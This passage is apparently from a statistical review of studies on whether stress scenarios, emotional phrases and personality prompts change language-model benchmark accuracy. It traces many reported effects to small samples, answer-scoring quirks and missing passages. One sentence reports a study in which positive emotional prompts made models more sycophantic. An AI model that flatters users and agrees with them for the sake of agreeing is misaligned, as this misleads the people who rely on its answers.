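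### The cue runs probably used about 50 questions per task

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so a score printed to four decimals limits how many questions there could have been. AQuA-RAT has 254 questions, and the default score of 0.8898 matches 226 correct answers. The usual score under a cue, 0.9592, is impossible with 254 questions, because 243 correct answers give 0.9567 and 244 give 0.9606. It does match 47 correct answers out of 49.

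The same calculation works across the whole row. Here are the default scores and the Home with Unemployment scores, each with a matching fraction.

| Task | Default | Fraction | Home, unemployment | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT | 0.8898 | 226/254 | 0.9592 | 47/49 |
| LogiQA | 0.3748 | 244/651 | 0.3800 | 19/50 |
| LSAT-AR | 0.1783 | 41/230 | 0.1739 | 8/46 |
| LSAT-LR | 0.4059 | 207/510 | 0.4000 | 20/50 |
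| LSAT-RC | 0.5204 | 140/269 | 0.5306 | 26/49 |
| SAT-English | 0.5922 | 122/206 | 0.6327 | 31/49 |
| SAT-Math | 0.9591 | 211/220 | 0.9800 | 49/50 |

All seven default scores match the full test sets. An arbitrary four-decimal number would match a given test set only about 2 to 7% of the time, so seven matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Like the Home with Unemployment scores, the scores under the other nine combinations fit 45 to 50 questions per task. LSAT-LR and SAT-Math always fit exactly 50.

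This is an inference from the published decimals, as Yu and colleagues don't mention a subset. Averaging three or five runs on the full AQuA-RAT test set can't produce 0.9592 either. A limit of 50 questions per task is a more natural explanation, since researchers often use such limits to save time and money. EvalScope's documentation shows a setting that restricts a run to a few questions, with a comment that it should be removed for a formal evaluation. The denominators below 50 would then come from answers that the scoring script couldn't read and left out.

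If this is right, the cue runs and the default run differ in their questions as well as their prompts. The accuracy shift then includes any difference in difficulty between the 50 questions and the full set. The two mathematics tasks show how much this could matter. SAT-Math is 98.0% under all ten combinations, and AQuA-RAT is 95.9% under eight of them. Compared with the default, these scores amount to three or four extra correct answers on AQuA-RAT and one on SAT-Math. Together they add

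$$\frac{(95.92-88.98)+(98.00-95.91)}{7} \approx 1.3$$

points to the average shift of a typical row. That is about half of the mean shift across the ten combinations, which is 2.5 points. Without these two tasks, the average shift is negative for Work with New relationship and Vehicle with Divorce.

The near-constant scores also suggest that every cue run used the same questions. Suppose each run had drawn its own 50 SAT-Math questions and the model answered 98% of such questions correctly. The chance of getting exactly 49 right would be about 37% in any one run, but only about 1 in 20,000 in all ten. A fixed set of 50 questions, one of which the model always gets wrong, would easily produce this result.

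The missing answers are a smaller problem. The default run's scores are calculated over the full test sets, so it apparently counted unreadable answers as wrong, while the cue runs apparently left them out. Leaving out an unreadable answer raises the score. For example, 47 correct answers are 95.9% of 49 but 94.0% of 50. If every cue run had 50 questions and the missing answers counted as wrong, the mean shift across the ten combinations would fall from 2.5 to 1.8 points, and the shift for Work with New relationship would fall to zero.

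### How large a shift could chance produce?

With 50 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. It is smaller for the two mathematics tasks, about 3 points for AQuA-RAT and 2 for SAT-Math, because those scores are close to 100%.

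Averaging seven tasks reduces the error. For the difference between a cue run and the default run, the standard error is

$$SE(\bar\Delta) = \frac{1}{7}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{7}\left[\frac{p_t^{\text{cue}}(1-p_t^{\text{cue}})}{n_t^{\text{cue}}} + \frac{p_t^{\text{default}}(1-p_t^{\text{default}})}{n_t^{\text{default}}}\right]}.$$

For Home with Unemployment, the cue terms add up to 0.0237 and the default terms to 0.0041. The standard error is the square root of their total, 0.167, divided by seven, which gives 0.024, or 2.4 points. The combination's shift of 1.94 points is therefore 0.8 standard errors from zero. By the usual convention, researchers treat a shift as distinguishable from chance only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 4.7 points. None of the ten combinations meets that threshold. Home with Divorce comes closest, with a shift of 4.39 points, or about 1.85 standard errors.

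This calculation treats the two runs as independent samples of questions. If the 50 questions are a random part of the full set and the model answers each question the same way in both runs, the standard error is about 2.1 points instead. Home with Divorce would then just pass the threshold, at 2.1 standard errors, and the other nine would not. Even with no real effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time.

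All ten average shifts are positive, but they aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than ten coin flips all coming up heads, which happens about once in a thousand attempts. Every shift uses the same default run, and probably the same 50 questions per task. If those questions are a little easier than the rest, every combination will appear to improve, whatever its prompt contains.

An LSAT experiment shows how misleading a small test can be. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) LSAT questions under three prompts. The first simply asked for the answer, the second described an expert instructor and a method, and the third demanded only a letter. On a test of 77 questions, a small model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% respectively, a statistically significant difference.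 On 1,037 other questions, the same model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, so the apparent 17-point gap between the first and third prompts disappeared.

The AGIEval experiment doesn't show that situational cues have no effect, either. With a standard error of 2.4 points, a single comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true average effect of about 6.7 points. It would usually miss a cue that lowered the model's score by 3 points. Running all 2,340 questions under both conditions would cut the standard error to about 1.3 points, and comparing the answers question by question could reduce it further.

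### The baseline is implausibly low

On LSAT-AR, the default run got 41 of 230 questions right. Guessing among five options would get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the default score is consistent with guessing. The cue runs' scores are too, since they average 20.9% and vary between combinations by about 6 percentage points, the variation expected from guessing on about 47 questions.

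The second-largest average shift in the table is 3.78 points, for Bar with New relationship. More than half of it comes from LSAT-AR, where the score rises from 17.8% to 33.3%. If the model was guessing on LSAT-AR, chance explains both this rise and the low scores that Yu and colleagues attribute to reduced Conscientiousness.

GPT-OSS-120b should do far better than guessing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for the model's lowest to highest reasoning settings. They range from 67.1 to 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 85.9 to 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

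Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) also included LSAT questions when they tested GPT-OSS-120b in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave it competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and 1,585 LSAT logic puzzles from a dataset that AGIEval also draws on. Their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and allowed up to 8,192 tokens (word pieces) of output. The model averaged 81% over the three sets, the highest of the twelve models they tested. If each set counts equally in that average, the model must have got at least 41% of the LSAT puzzles right, even with perfect scores on the other two sets, which is more than twice the default run's 17.8%.

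The default scores on the other two LSAT tasks are also low. GPT-OSS-120b got 40.6% on logical reasoning and 52.0% on reading comprehension. In Ku's larger test, the six larger reasoning models scored between 92.9% and 99.1% on these two kinds of question, and one of the two small models, with 7 billion parameters, scored 54.0% and 60.9%. Ku used more recent LSAT questions than AGIEval's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a model as strong as GPT-OSS-120b should not score lower than a 7-billion-parameter model.

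### Were the passages missing?

The low scores are spread unevenly across the exam. The next table compares the default run with the GPT-4 results that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, for which they told the model to think step by step.

| Task | GPT-OSS-120b, default | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| SAT-Math | 95.9 | 95.0 |
| LogiQA | 37.5 | 57.8 |
| LSAT-AR | 17.8 | 34.4 |
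| LSAT-LR | 40.6 | 80.6 |
| LSAT-RC | 52.0 | 85.1 |
| SAT-English | 59.2 | 85.9 |

GPT-OSS-120b matches or beats the older model on the two mathematics tasks and trails it by 17 to 40 points on the other five. Those five tasks rely on AGIEval's separate passage field, which most mathematics questions don't need. A script that sent the model only the question and answer options would lower the scores on those five tasks without affecting the mathematics scores.

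Zhong and colleagues measured how much removing the passage lowers accuracy on SAT-English. When GPT-4 answered immediately, it scored 88.8% with the passage and 51.0% without it. When they also showed it five worked examples, it scored 63.6% without the passage. GPT-OSS-120b's score of 59.2% is between GPT-4's two scores without the passage and far below all of GPT-4's scores with it.

The score without the passage was 51%, compared with 25% for guessing on a four-option test. A model can rule out some answer options without the passage, because they are implausible in any passage or contradict facts from its training. This would explain why GPT-OSS-120b stays above chance on LogiQA, LSAT-LR, LSAT-RC and SAT-English.

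LSAT-AR offers few such clues. Each question supplies premises and asks which statement must be true, could be true, must be false or could be false given those premises (*Draft-and-Prune*, 2026). For example, if the premises are rules about the order in which six people give talks, and the question asks who could speak third, a model without the rules has no basis for excluding anyone. A model that was not given the premises would score about 20%, as GPT-OSS-120b did. *Draft-and-Prune* also reports annotation errors in the public test set, but the answer key would have to be wrong on most questions to reduce a capable model's score to chance, and GPT-4 scored well above chance on LSAT-AR in 2023.

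The missing-passage explanation is still a hypothesis, and one result may count against it. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step without the SAT-English passage, its score fell to 25.2%. GPT-OSS-120b also reasons before it answers, so we might expect it to score closer to 25% than to 59% without passages. But the two models are very different, and GPT-4's score may be low partly because some replies named no option.

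The main alternative explanation is that the model reasoned correctly but the scoring script found no answer letter in its reply or read the wrong one. Long problems are most likely to cause this, because the model can reach its output limit before it gives an answer. This could also explain why the mathematics tasks came out well.

The scores under the cues count against the simplest version of this explanation. If the script left out unreadable answers, as the denominators suggest, the remaining answers should be as accurate as the model's usual ones. On LSAT-AR, about 95% of the answers remained, but only a fifth of those were correct, so unfinished replies can't account for the low score. For the explanation to hold, the script would have to have misread letters, and much more often on the law and language tasks than on AQuA-RAT, which also has five options.

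Answering without reasoning is an even weaker explanation. Ku switched off the reasoning phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and their LSAT accuracy fell by at most 8 points.

Whatever lowered the baseline probably affected the cue runs too. Averaged over the ten combinations, scores on LogiQA, LSAT-LR and LSAT-RC are all within a point of the default. So the problem doesn't bias the comparison, but it changes what the experiment measured. If the passages were missing, five of the seven tasks tested how well the model guesses from the answer options alone. The other two, AQuA-RAT and SAT-Math, left little room for improvement.

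Rerunning the default condition on all seven tasks, once with the passages and once without, would decide between the explanations. If the passages were missing, the run without them should reproduce scores near 18% on LSAT-AR and 59% on SAT-English, and LSAT-AR should be well above chance with them. If the scores without passages are quite different, extraction is the more likely cause, which someone could check by reading a few dozen replies.

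Yu and colleagues may be able to settle the matter without a new run. They write that their prompts and evaluation scripts are open source, and checking any saved exam prompt would show whether it contains a passage. If they also kept the default run's answers, they could rescore that run on the 50 questions per task that the cue runs appear to have used, so that differences in difficulty would not affect the comparison.

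## Do stressful or emotional prompts change accuracy?

Yu and colleagues' divorce and unemployment prompts slightly raised GPT-OSS-120b's average AGIEval accuracy, but the increases were within sampling error. In other studies, putting stressful scenarios, anxious stories or emotional phrases before test questions usually changed average accuracy by about two percentage points or less. The main exception is a 2024 experiment in which one small model's score doubled as the prompts became more stressful, but that rise probably came from how the scoring software read the model's answers.

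### Ten levels of stress

In *StressPrompt*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the earlier test most similar to PTCBench. They wrote 100 prompts describing situations with more or less pressure, based on four psychological theories of stress. One of these theories holds that work is stressful when its demands are high and the worker has little control. Twenty people rated every prompt from 1 to 10, and each prompt's stress level was its average rating, rounded to a whole number. The raters agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89.

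Shen and colleagues used each prompt as a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the question. They tested seven open models released in 2024 on standard benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same tests with "you are a helpful assistant" and "let's think step by step".

They concluded that models, like people, perform best under moderate stress and worse when stress is low or high, which forms an inverted U on a graph. The human version is the Yerkes-Dodson law, which Vol (2012), in *Simple Quantum Model of Learning Explains the Yerkes-Dodson Law in Psychology*, dates to experiments from 1908. On harder tasks, people peak at a lower stress level and then get worse faster as stress rises, according to *Call-Center Staff Scheduling Considering Performance Evolution under Emotional Stress* (2025). Shen and colleagues report a similar pattern in models, whose performance peaked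 at a lower stress level on logic puzzles about seven objects than on questions about dates.

Their main table gives detailed results for two of the seven models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. Here are the scores, in percent, for the "helpful assistant" baseline and four stress levels.

| Model | Benchmark | Content | Baseline | Level 1 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
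| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | Broad exam, 4 options | 35.07 | 27.50 | 56.02 | 55.60 | 53.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU-Pro | Harder exam, 10 options | 11.35 | 11.38 | 11.46 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 40.07 | 33.99 | 42.11 | 41.19 | 40.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | GPQA | Graduate-level science | 25.91 | 25.72 | 27.35 | 26.77 | 25.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 35.03 | 34.68 | 35.38 | 35.13 | 35.18 |
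| Llama-3-8B | MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 2.93 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | IFEval | Following instructions | 78.54 | 77.31 | 76.95 | 78.03 | 77.60 |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | Broad exam, 4 options | 70.29 | 69.84 | 69.96 | 70.08 | 70.05 |
| Phi-3-mini | BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 54.08 | 54.17 | 54.23 | 54.31 | 53.56 |
| Phi-3-mini | MATH | Competition mathematics | 9.21 | 9.21 | 9.54 | 10.02 | 9.81 |

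Only Llama's MMLU score changes dramatically. It stays below 30% at levels 1 to 3, then reaches 56% at level 5. With about ten prompts per level, the rise between levels 1 and 5 is about 14 standard errors, so it isn't chance. The pattern looks more like a step up than an inverted U, because the fall after level 5 is much less certain. The score drops by 3 points between levels 5 and 10, about 1.1 standard errors, and at level 10 it is still 18 points above the baseline.

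Phi-3-mini's MMLU score varies by only a quarter of a point across all ten levels and is always slightly below its baseline. Its MATH score rises by about one point across the levels and then falls.

Two of the paper's claims don't fit these results either. Shen and colleagues say stress has a particularly pronounced effect on MMLU-Pro, but Llama's score there changes by about a tenth of a point. They also say moderate stress improves instruction following, but Llama's lowest IFEval score is at stress level 5, and its scores at all ten levels are below the baseline.

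### Llama's baseline is half of what it should be

Meta, which developed Llama 3, reports an MMLU score of 68.4% for the 8B instruction-tuned model, nearly twice the StressPrompt baseline. Meta's figures for this model family appear sound, since it reports 66.6% for the base version and Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives 66.8%. Meta put five worked examples in each prompt, which usually helps, but the lack of examples in StressPrompt can't easily explain a 33-point gap when the smaller Phi-3-mini scored 70% in the same experiment. Even at the stress level where it scored highest, Llama remained 12 points below Meta's figure.

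The MMLU-Pro score is even stranger. Llama scored 11.35% with both baseline instructions and again at levels 8, 9 and 10, where the standard deviation between prompts was 0.00. Guessing gets about 10% on this test, according to EvalScope's *MMLU-Pro*. The scores would be identical if the software recorded the same letter for every question, because each score would then be the share of questions for which that letter is correct. Different prompts would be unlikely to produce identical scores if the model were working out the answers. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B scored 34.0% on MMLU-Pro, according to a results file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so models of this kind can do much better than guessing.

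Shen and colleagues cite Llama's rise from 0.04% to 2.93% on MATH as evidence that moderate stress helps problem-solving. A score of 0.04% is one correct answer in 2,500. Meta reports 30.0% for Llama, but it gave the model worked examples and probably used easier problems, since Shen and colleagues appear to have used a version of MATH containing only hard problems. The fine-tuned model in the Hugging Face file scored between 3.7% and 16.6% on three of the hard MATH categories.

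### How a prompt can raise a score without improving reasoning

Evaluation software commonly scores a multiple-choice question either by having the model write a reply and finding the chosen option in it, or by skipping the reply and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers as the next piece of text. Shen and colleagues used a public evaluation program, the LM Evaluation Harness, with its default settings. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the harness had been updated in 2023 to score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, a method that involves no written reasoning.

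This method works well if the model is about to answer with a letter. But a chat model may be about to write "Sure, let's look at this", and the software will still pick the most probable of the four letters, which may have little to do with the model's eventual answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the two methods and reports that first-token probabilities badly misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models. The probabilities are also more sensitive than the written answers to the format of the prompt.

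The size of the problem depends on the model. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives MMLU scores under both methods for four instruction-tuned models.

| Model | First token | Written answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 30.2 | 50.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.9 | 43.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2 | 47.6 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2 | 53.6 | 0.4 |

Gemma's score rises by 20 points with no change in the model's knowledge. A system prompt that makes a model more likely to start its answer with a bare letter could have the same effect.

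To see how this could produce the StressPrompt curve, suppose the software picks up the model's real answer on a share $r$ of the questions and an arbitrary letter on the rest. If the model's true accuracy is $q$ and guessing gets $g$, the measured accuracy is

$$p = rq + (1-r)g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{p-g}{q-g}.$$

If $q$ is fixed at Meta's 68.4% and $g$ at 25%, Llama's scores correspond to a readable share of 6% at level 1, 23% at the baseline, 71% at level 5 and 65% at level 10. Changes in readability alone could therefore produce the entire curve, with no change in the model's ability. A model whose answers are nearly always readable would have a flat curve, like Phi-3-mini's.

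The spread within each level also suggests that something other than stress affects the score. At level 3, Llama averages 29% with a standard deviation of 11 points. Since the average is so close to chance, a few prompts must have scored far higher than the rest, although people had rated them all about equally stressful. Some feature of the wording, such as a mention of a test or a demand for a quick reply, might have led the model to answer with a letter. If such wording is more common in stressful prompts, the score would rise with stress.

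MATH has a different readability problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that software that scores written answers often requires an exact match, which can depend on a rigid phrase such as "The answer is". A model can solve the problem and get no credit because it words its conclusion differently.

This explanation is an inference from the scores, but anyone with the prompts could test it by having Llama write full answers at each stress level, extracting the chosen option and recording how often extraction fails. If the curve disappears, the stress prompts changed only the format. Written answers are also an imperfect measure because, as *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) acknowledges, the score then partly depends on how well a model follows formatting instructions.

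Shen and colleagues also recorded the models' activations and found that the deeper layers separate low-stress from high-stress prompts. But a model has to represent the difference between a calm scene and a crisis to process the text, and the finding doesn't connect that difference to the accuracy of later answers. They also didn't give the models a questionnaire, so their stress levels describe how people perceive the prompts, not the models' self-reports.

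### Encouraging and discouraging phrases

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added one of eleven phrases, such as "This is very important to my career", to the end of a prompt. They called the method EmotionPrompt and tested it on six models, including GPT-4. They reported relative improvements of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 115% on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

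Their own table gives a much smaller effect when it averages over the eleven phrases.

| Test | Original prompt | Average phrase | Best phrase for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

A user who picks one of the phrases at random can expect gains of 0.33, 2.05 and 0.45 points. The headline percentages match the last column, for which Li and colleagues looked at the scores and chose the best of the eleven phrases for each task. This choice inflates the result even if no phrase has any effect. If eleven scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest will typically be nearly 5 points above it.

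The 115% also depends on a very low starting point. It is the mean of two increases that Li and colleagues got with the best phrases: 17% over the original human-written prompts and 213% over prompts written by a program called APE. The APE prompts scored only 2.39 on the BIG-Bench scale, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert performance, and the best phrases raised this to 7.47.

On Instruction Induction without examples, the phrases on average lowered the scores of three of the six models, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96. Answer format may matter here too. Adding "Let's think step by step" had greatly improved GPT-4's mathematics on AGIEval, but it lowered the model's score on the Instruction Induction tasks from 80.75 to 59.72, most likely because the longer replies didn't match the short answers required for scoring.

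*NegativePrompt* (2024) instead tests ten discouraging phrases, with wording such as "beyond your skill", on the same 45 tasks and five of the same models. It reports relative improvements of 12.89% and 46.25%. If the emotion itself drove the scores, encouragement and discouragement would probably not both help. A simpler explanation is something they share, such as extra emphasis on the task, or the general effect of rewording a prompt. In PTCBench, accuracy similarly rose about as much after happy events as after unhappy ones.

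### Emotional prefixes on newer models

The most thorough recent test, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found little effect. The researchers put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." The main experiment covered three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2) and six benchmarks. Most accuracy shifts were close to zero. The largest were on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt there.

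Making the emotion stronger had little effect on accuracy. On medical exam questions, Zhao and colleagues compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other five emotions. All three models stayed near their baseline accuracy, with at most a mild decline. If StressPrompt's inverted U applied here, accuracy would peak at some middle intensity, but no such peak appeared consistently.

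For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they also tested GPT-OSS, the model family Yu and colleagues used in their AGIEval experiment. They varied the position of the emotional sentence and, in a separate condition, paraphrased the question. The table gives shifts from the baseline in percentage points, averaged over the six emotions.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Emotional sentence first | Range across emotions | Paraphrased question |
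|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.97 | +0.1 | −0.35 to +0.45 | −2.9 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | −1.0 | −1.80 to +0.23 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.00 | −0.1 | −0.38 to +0.12 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.93 | 0.0 | −0.19 to +0.22 | −3.4 |

GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, is the only model with a noticeable decline. Its biggest drop, 1.80 points for anger, is about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent, which is unsurprising among 24 comparisons. But across all three positions of the sentence, 17 of its 18 scores are below the baseline. All 18 are compared with the same baseline run, so about a dozen lucky answers in that run would be enough to explain the pattern. A true drop of one point is also possible, which would be opposite to the gains that Yu and colleagues report after divorce and unemployment.

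Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy by around three to four points in every model, far more than adding the emotional sentence did. Some of the paraphrases may have damaged the problems. All four models lost 6.6 to 7.8 points on the "surprise" version, and surprise alone would be unlikely to lower accuracy by such similar amounts in such different models.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program, EmotionRL, to choose one of the six emotions for each question. It did better than the average result from using the same emotion for every question. They take this as evidence that emotional wording carries a usable signal. But a program that chooses among six unemotional rewordings might do just as well, which they didn't test.

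One recent study found larger effects. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, varied the strength of four emotions and report that positive ones made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic, meaning that the model was more inclined to agree with the user.

The sentences in Zhao and colleagues' experiment describe the user's feelings, but PTCBench tells the model to imagine its own divorce. A model could ignore an upset user and still respond when told to be upset itself.

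### Anxious stories and neutral ones

To separate the effect of emotion from the effect of adding text, researchers need a neutral text of similar length. Li and colleagues compared their emotional phrases with the original prompt and with prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' baseline leaves out the emotional sentence, and the two StressPrompt baselines are short instructions. StressPrompt also compares calm scenarios with stressful ones, but it doesn't include a neutral text on another subject. Two studies of anxiety include such a text and also measure what the model reports about itself.

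Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about current anxiety, with scores from 20 to 80. Its average was 30.8 with no added text, which counts as low anxiety in people. The average rose to 67.8, which counts as high, after a 300-word story (approximately) about a traumatic experience, such as an ambush or a car accident. A relaxation exercise after the story brought it down to 44.4. Neutral texts raised the score less than any of the traumatic stories did, so the emotional content affected the self-report. The researchers didn't test GPT-4 on any other task and left the effect on performance to future work.

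An earlier experiment, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023), did include a task. It tested twelve models and kept the six that answered an anxiety questionnaire consistently, including GPT-4 and Claude-1. Before each question, the models read a text of about 100 words that either described something that causes anxiety or stated a neutral fact, such as the origin of the chocolate chip cookie. All six models scored higher on anxiety after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

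The task was a set of ambiguous questions about social groups. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, and Coda-Forno and colleagues counted choosing either person as biased. The questions are designed to test bias, but they also measure accuracy because each has a correct answer.

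They then estimated how the chance $p$ of a biased answer depends on the type of text and on the anxiety score. Leaving out the terms for differences between models and for suspected leaks of the test into training data, the result is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + 0.71\,N + 0.62\,A + 0.08\,S,$$

where $N$ is 1 for a neutral text, $A$ is 1 for an anxious text, and $S$ is the questionnaire score. For a model that gives biased answers half the time, the neutral term alone raises the share to 67% and the anxious term alone to 65%. The difference between the two is not statistically significant. One extra unit of $S$ would raise the share from 50% to only 52%.

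Coda-Forno and colleagues found that anxious stories made models more biased, but a neutral story about cookies increased bias about as much. Without the neutral texts, they could easily have attributed the whole effect to anxiety. If $S$ is in points on the questionnaire's four-point scale, an anxious text that raises the score by one point more than the neutral text does changes the log-odds by $0.62 - 0.71 + 0.08 = -0.01$ relative to the neutral text, which is practically nothing.

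The neutral texts may have had an effect of their own. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that asking a model a factual question it can answer creates a context that calls for displaying knowledge. That could make the model less likely to answer that the information is missing.

The coefficient for the questionnaire score is small but statistically significant ($p = 0.02$), and it is the closest these studies come to linking a reported state to performance. The correlation was positive in four of the six models, but not in GPT-4 or Claude-1, which were also the least biased. GPT-4's training data had included the test, and Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected the same of Claude-1. Even in the other four models, the link may not be causal. The researchers varied the anxiety score by asking for texts about being "a little", "moderately" or "very" anxious, and these texts differ in content as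 well as in the score they produce.

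## What happens to accuracy when a prompt sets the trait directly?

A trait prompt states the personality a model should adopt, while stress scenarios and emotional phrases only imply one. Trait prompts also let researchers set one trait at a time. In a 2025 experiment on five models, a prompt describing GPT-4.1 as lazy, negligent and careless lowered its score on a broad exam by 17 points. The other 14 single-trait prompts changed that score by less than one point. The large drop looks more like GPT-4.1 following the prompt than a personality change weakening its reasoning.

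### From adjectives to an exam score

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues built trait prompts from pairs of opposite adjectives, with nine to twelve pairs for each trait. They report 104 pairs, but their printed prompts contain 104 adjectives, or 52 pairs. To set a trait, they listed all the adjectives for one end of it and put "extremely" before each. The low-Conscientiousness prompt begins "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description", followed by a description of the model as extremely unsure, messy, irresponsible, lazy, undisciplined, impractical, extravagant, disorganized, negligent and careless. The high version uses the opposites, such as orderly, hardworking and thorough.

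Fitz and colleagues put each description in the system prompt of GPT-4.1, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. None of these is a reasoning model. To check that the prompt worked, they gave the models the IPIP-NEO, a personality questionnaire with statements such as "I get chores done right away". GPT-4.1's average Conscientiousness fell from 4.05 to 1.10 under the low prompt and rose to 5.00 under the high one. This is a fairly weak check, because a model whose prompt describes it as extremely lazy can get a low score just by rewording that description.

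They then tested the models on MMLU, the broad four-option exam from the StressPrompt experiment, without worked examples. The table gives each model's percent accuracy with no personality prompt and the change in percentage points under each trait prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 84.6 | 77.8 | 63.5 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
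| Openness, high | −0.2 | −1.9 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Openness, medium | −0.1 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Openness, low | −0.4 | −5.4 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Conscientiousness, high | −0.1 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Conscientiousness, medium | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Conscientiousness, low | −16.8 | −8.0 | −4.6 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| Extraversion, high | −0.1 | −2.0 | −3.8 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
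| Extraversion, medium | −0.1 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Extraversion, low | −0.2 | −2.7 | −6.1 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| Agreeableness, high | +0.1 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Agreeableness, medium | 0.0 | −2.0 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Agreeableness, low | −0.8 | −4.4 | −10.9 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Neuroticism, high | −0.2 | −3.6 | −11.7 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Neuroticism, medium | −0.1 | −1.7 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
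| Neuroticism, low | −0.2 | −3.0 | −1.4 | −1.9 | −0.3 |

If the researchers ran all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, shifts smaller than about one point are within sampling error. Nearly all the shifts in the DeepSeek-V3 column and all but one for GPT-4.1 are that small.

The prompt that lowers accuracy most differs between models. It is low Conscientiousness for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B, high Neuroticism for Llama-3-8B, low Openness for Llama-4 Maverick and low Agreeableness for DeepSeek-V3. For Conscientiousness, the polarity gap (accuracy with the trait set high minus accuracy with it set low) ranges from 16.7 points in GPT-4.1 to 0.5 in DeepSeek-V3. Fitz and colleagues call low Conscientiousness catastrophic and describe substantial MMLU drops in all three models they discuss, but one of them, Llama-4 Maverick, lost only 2.7 points.

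Accuracy fell in 73 of the 75 combinations of prompt and model. Even telling a model that it is hardworking and thorough lowered its score slightly, so a small part of each change in accuracy probably comes from having a personality description in the prompt, regardless of its content.

In an appendix, the Conscientiousness result holds across changes in the prompt's tone, adjective order and closing instruction, and in the randomness of the model's output, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The summary table gives average MMLU accuracy as 86.2% under the high-Conscientiousness prompts and 82.2% under the low ones, a gap of 4.0 points. A worked example in the same appendix uses 84.6% and 70.0%, a gap of 14.6 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the summary table, scores also varied about four times as much between versions of the low prompt as between versions of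 the high one, so the exact wording matters more when the prompt describes a careless personality.

### Why "medium" is not a neutral setting

The medium prompt tells the model to be neither high nor low on a trait. With no personality prompt, GPT-4.1 scores well above the midpoint of 3 on Openness, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness, and below it on Neuroticism. The medium setting therefore changes the model's default personality, as Fitz and colleagues point out.

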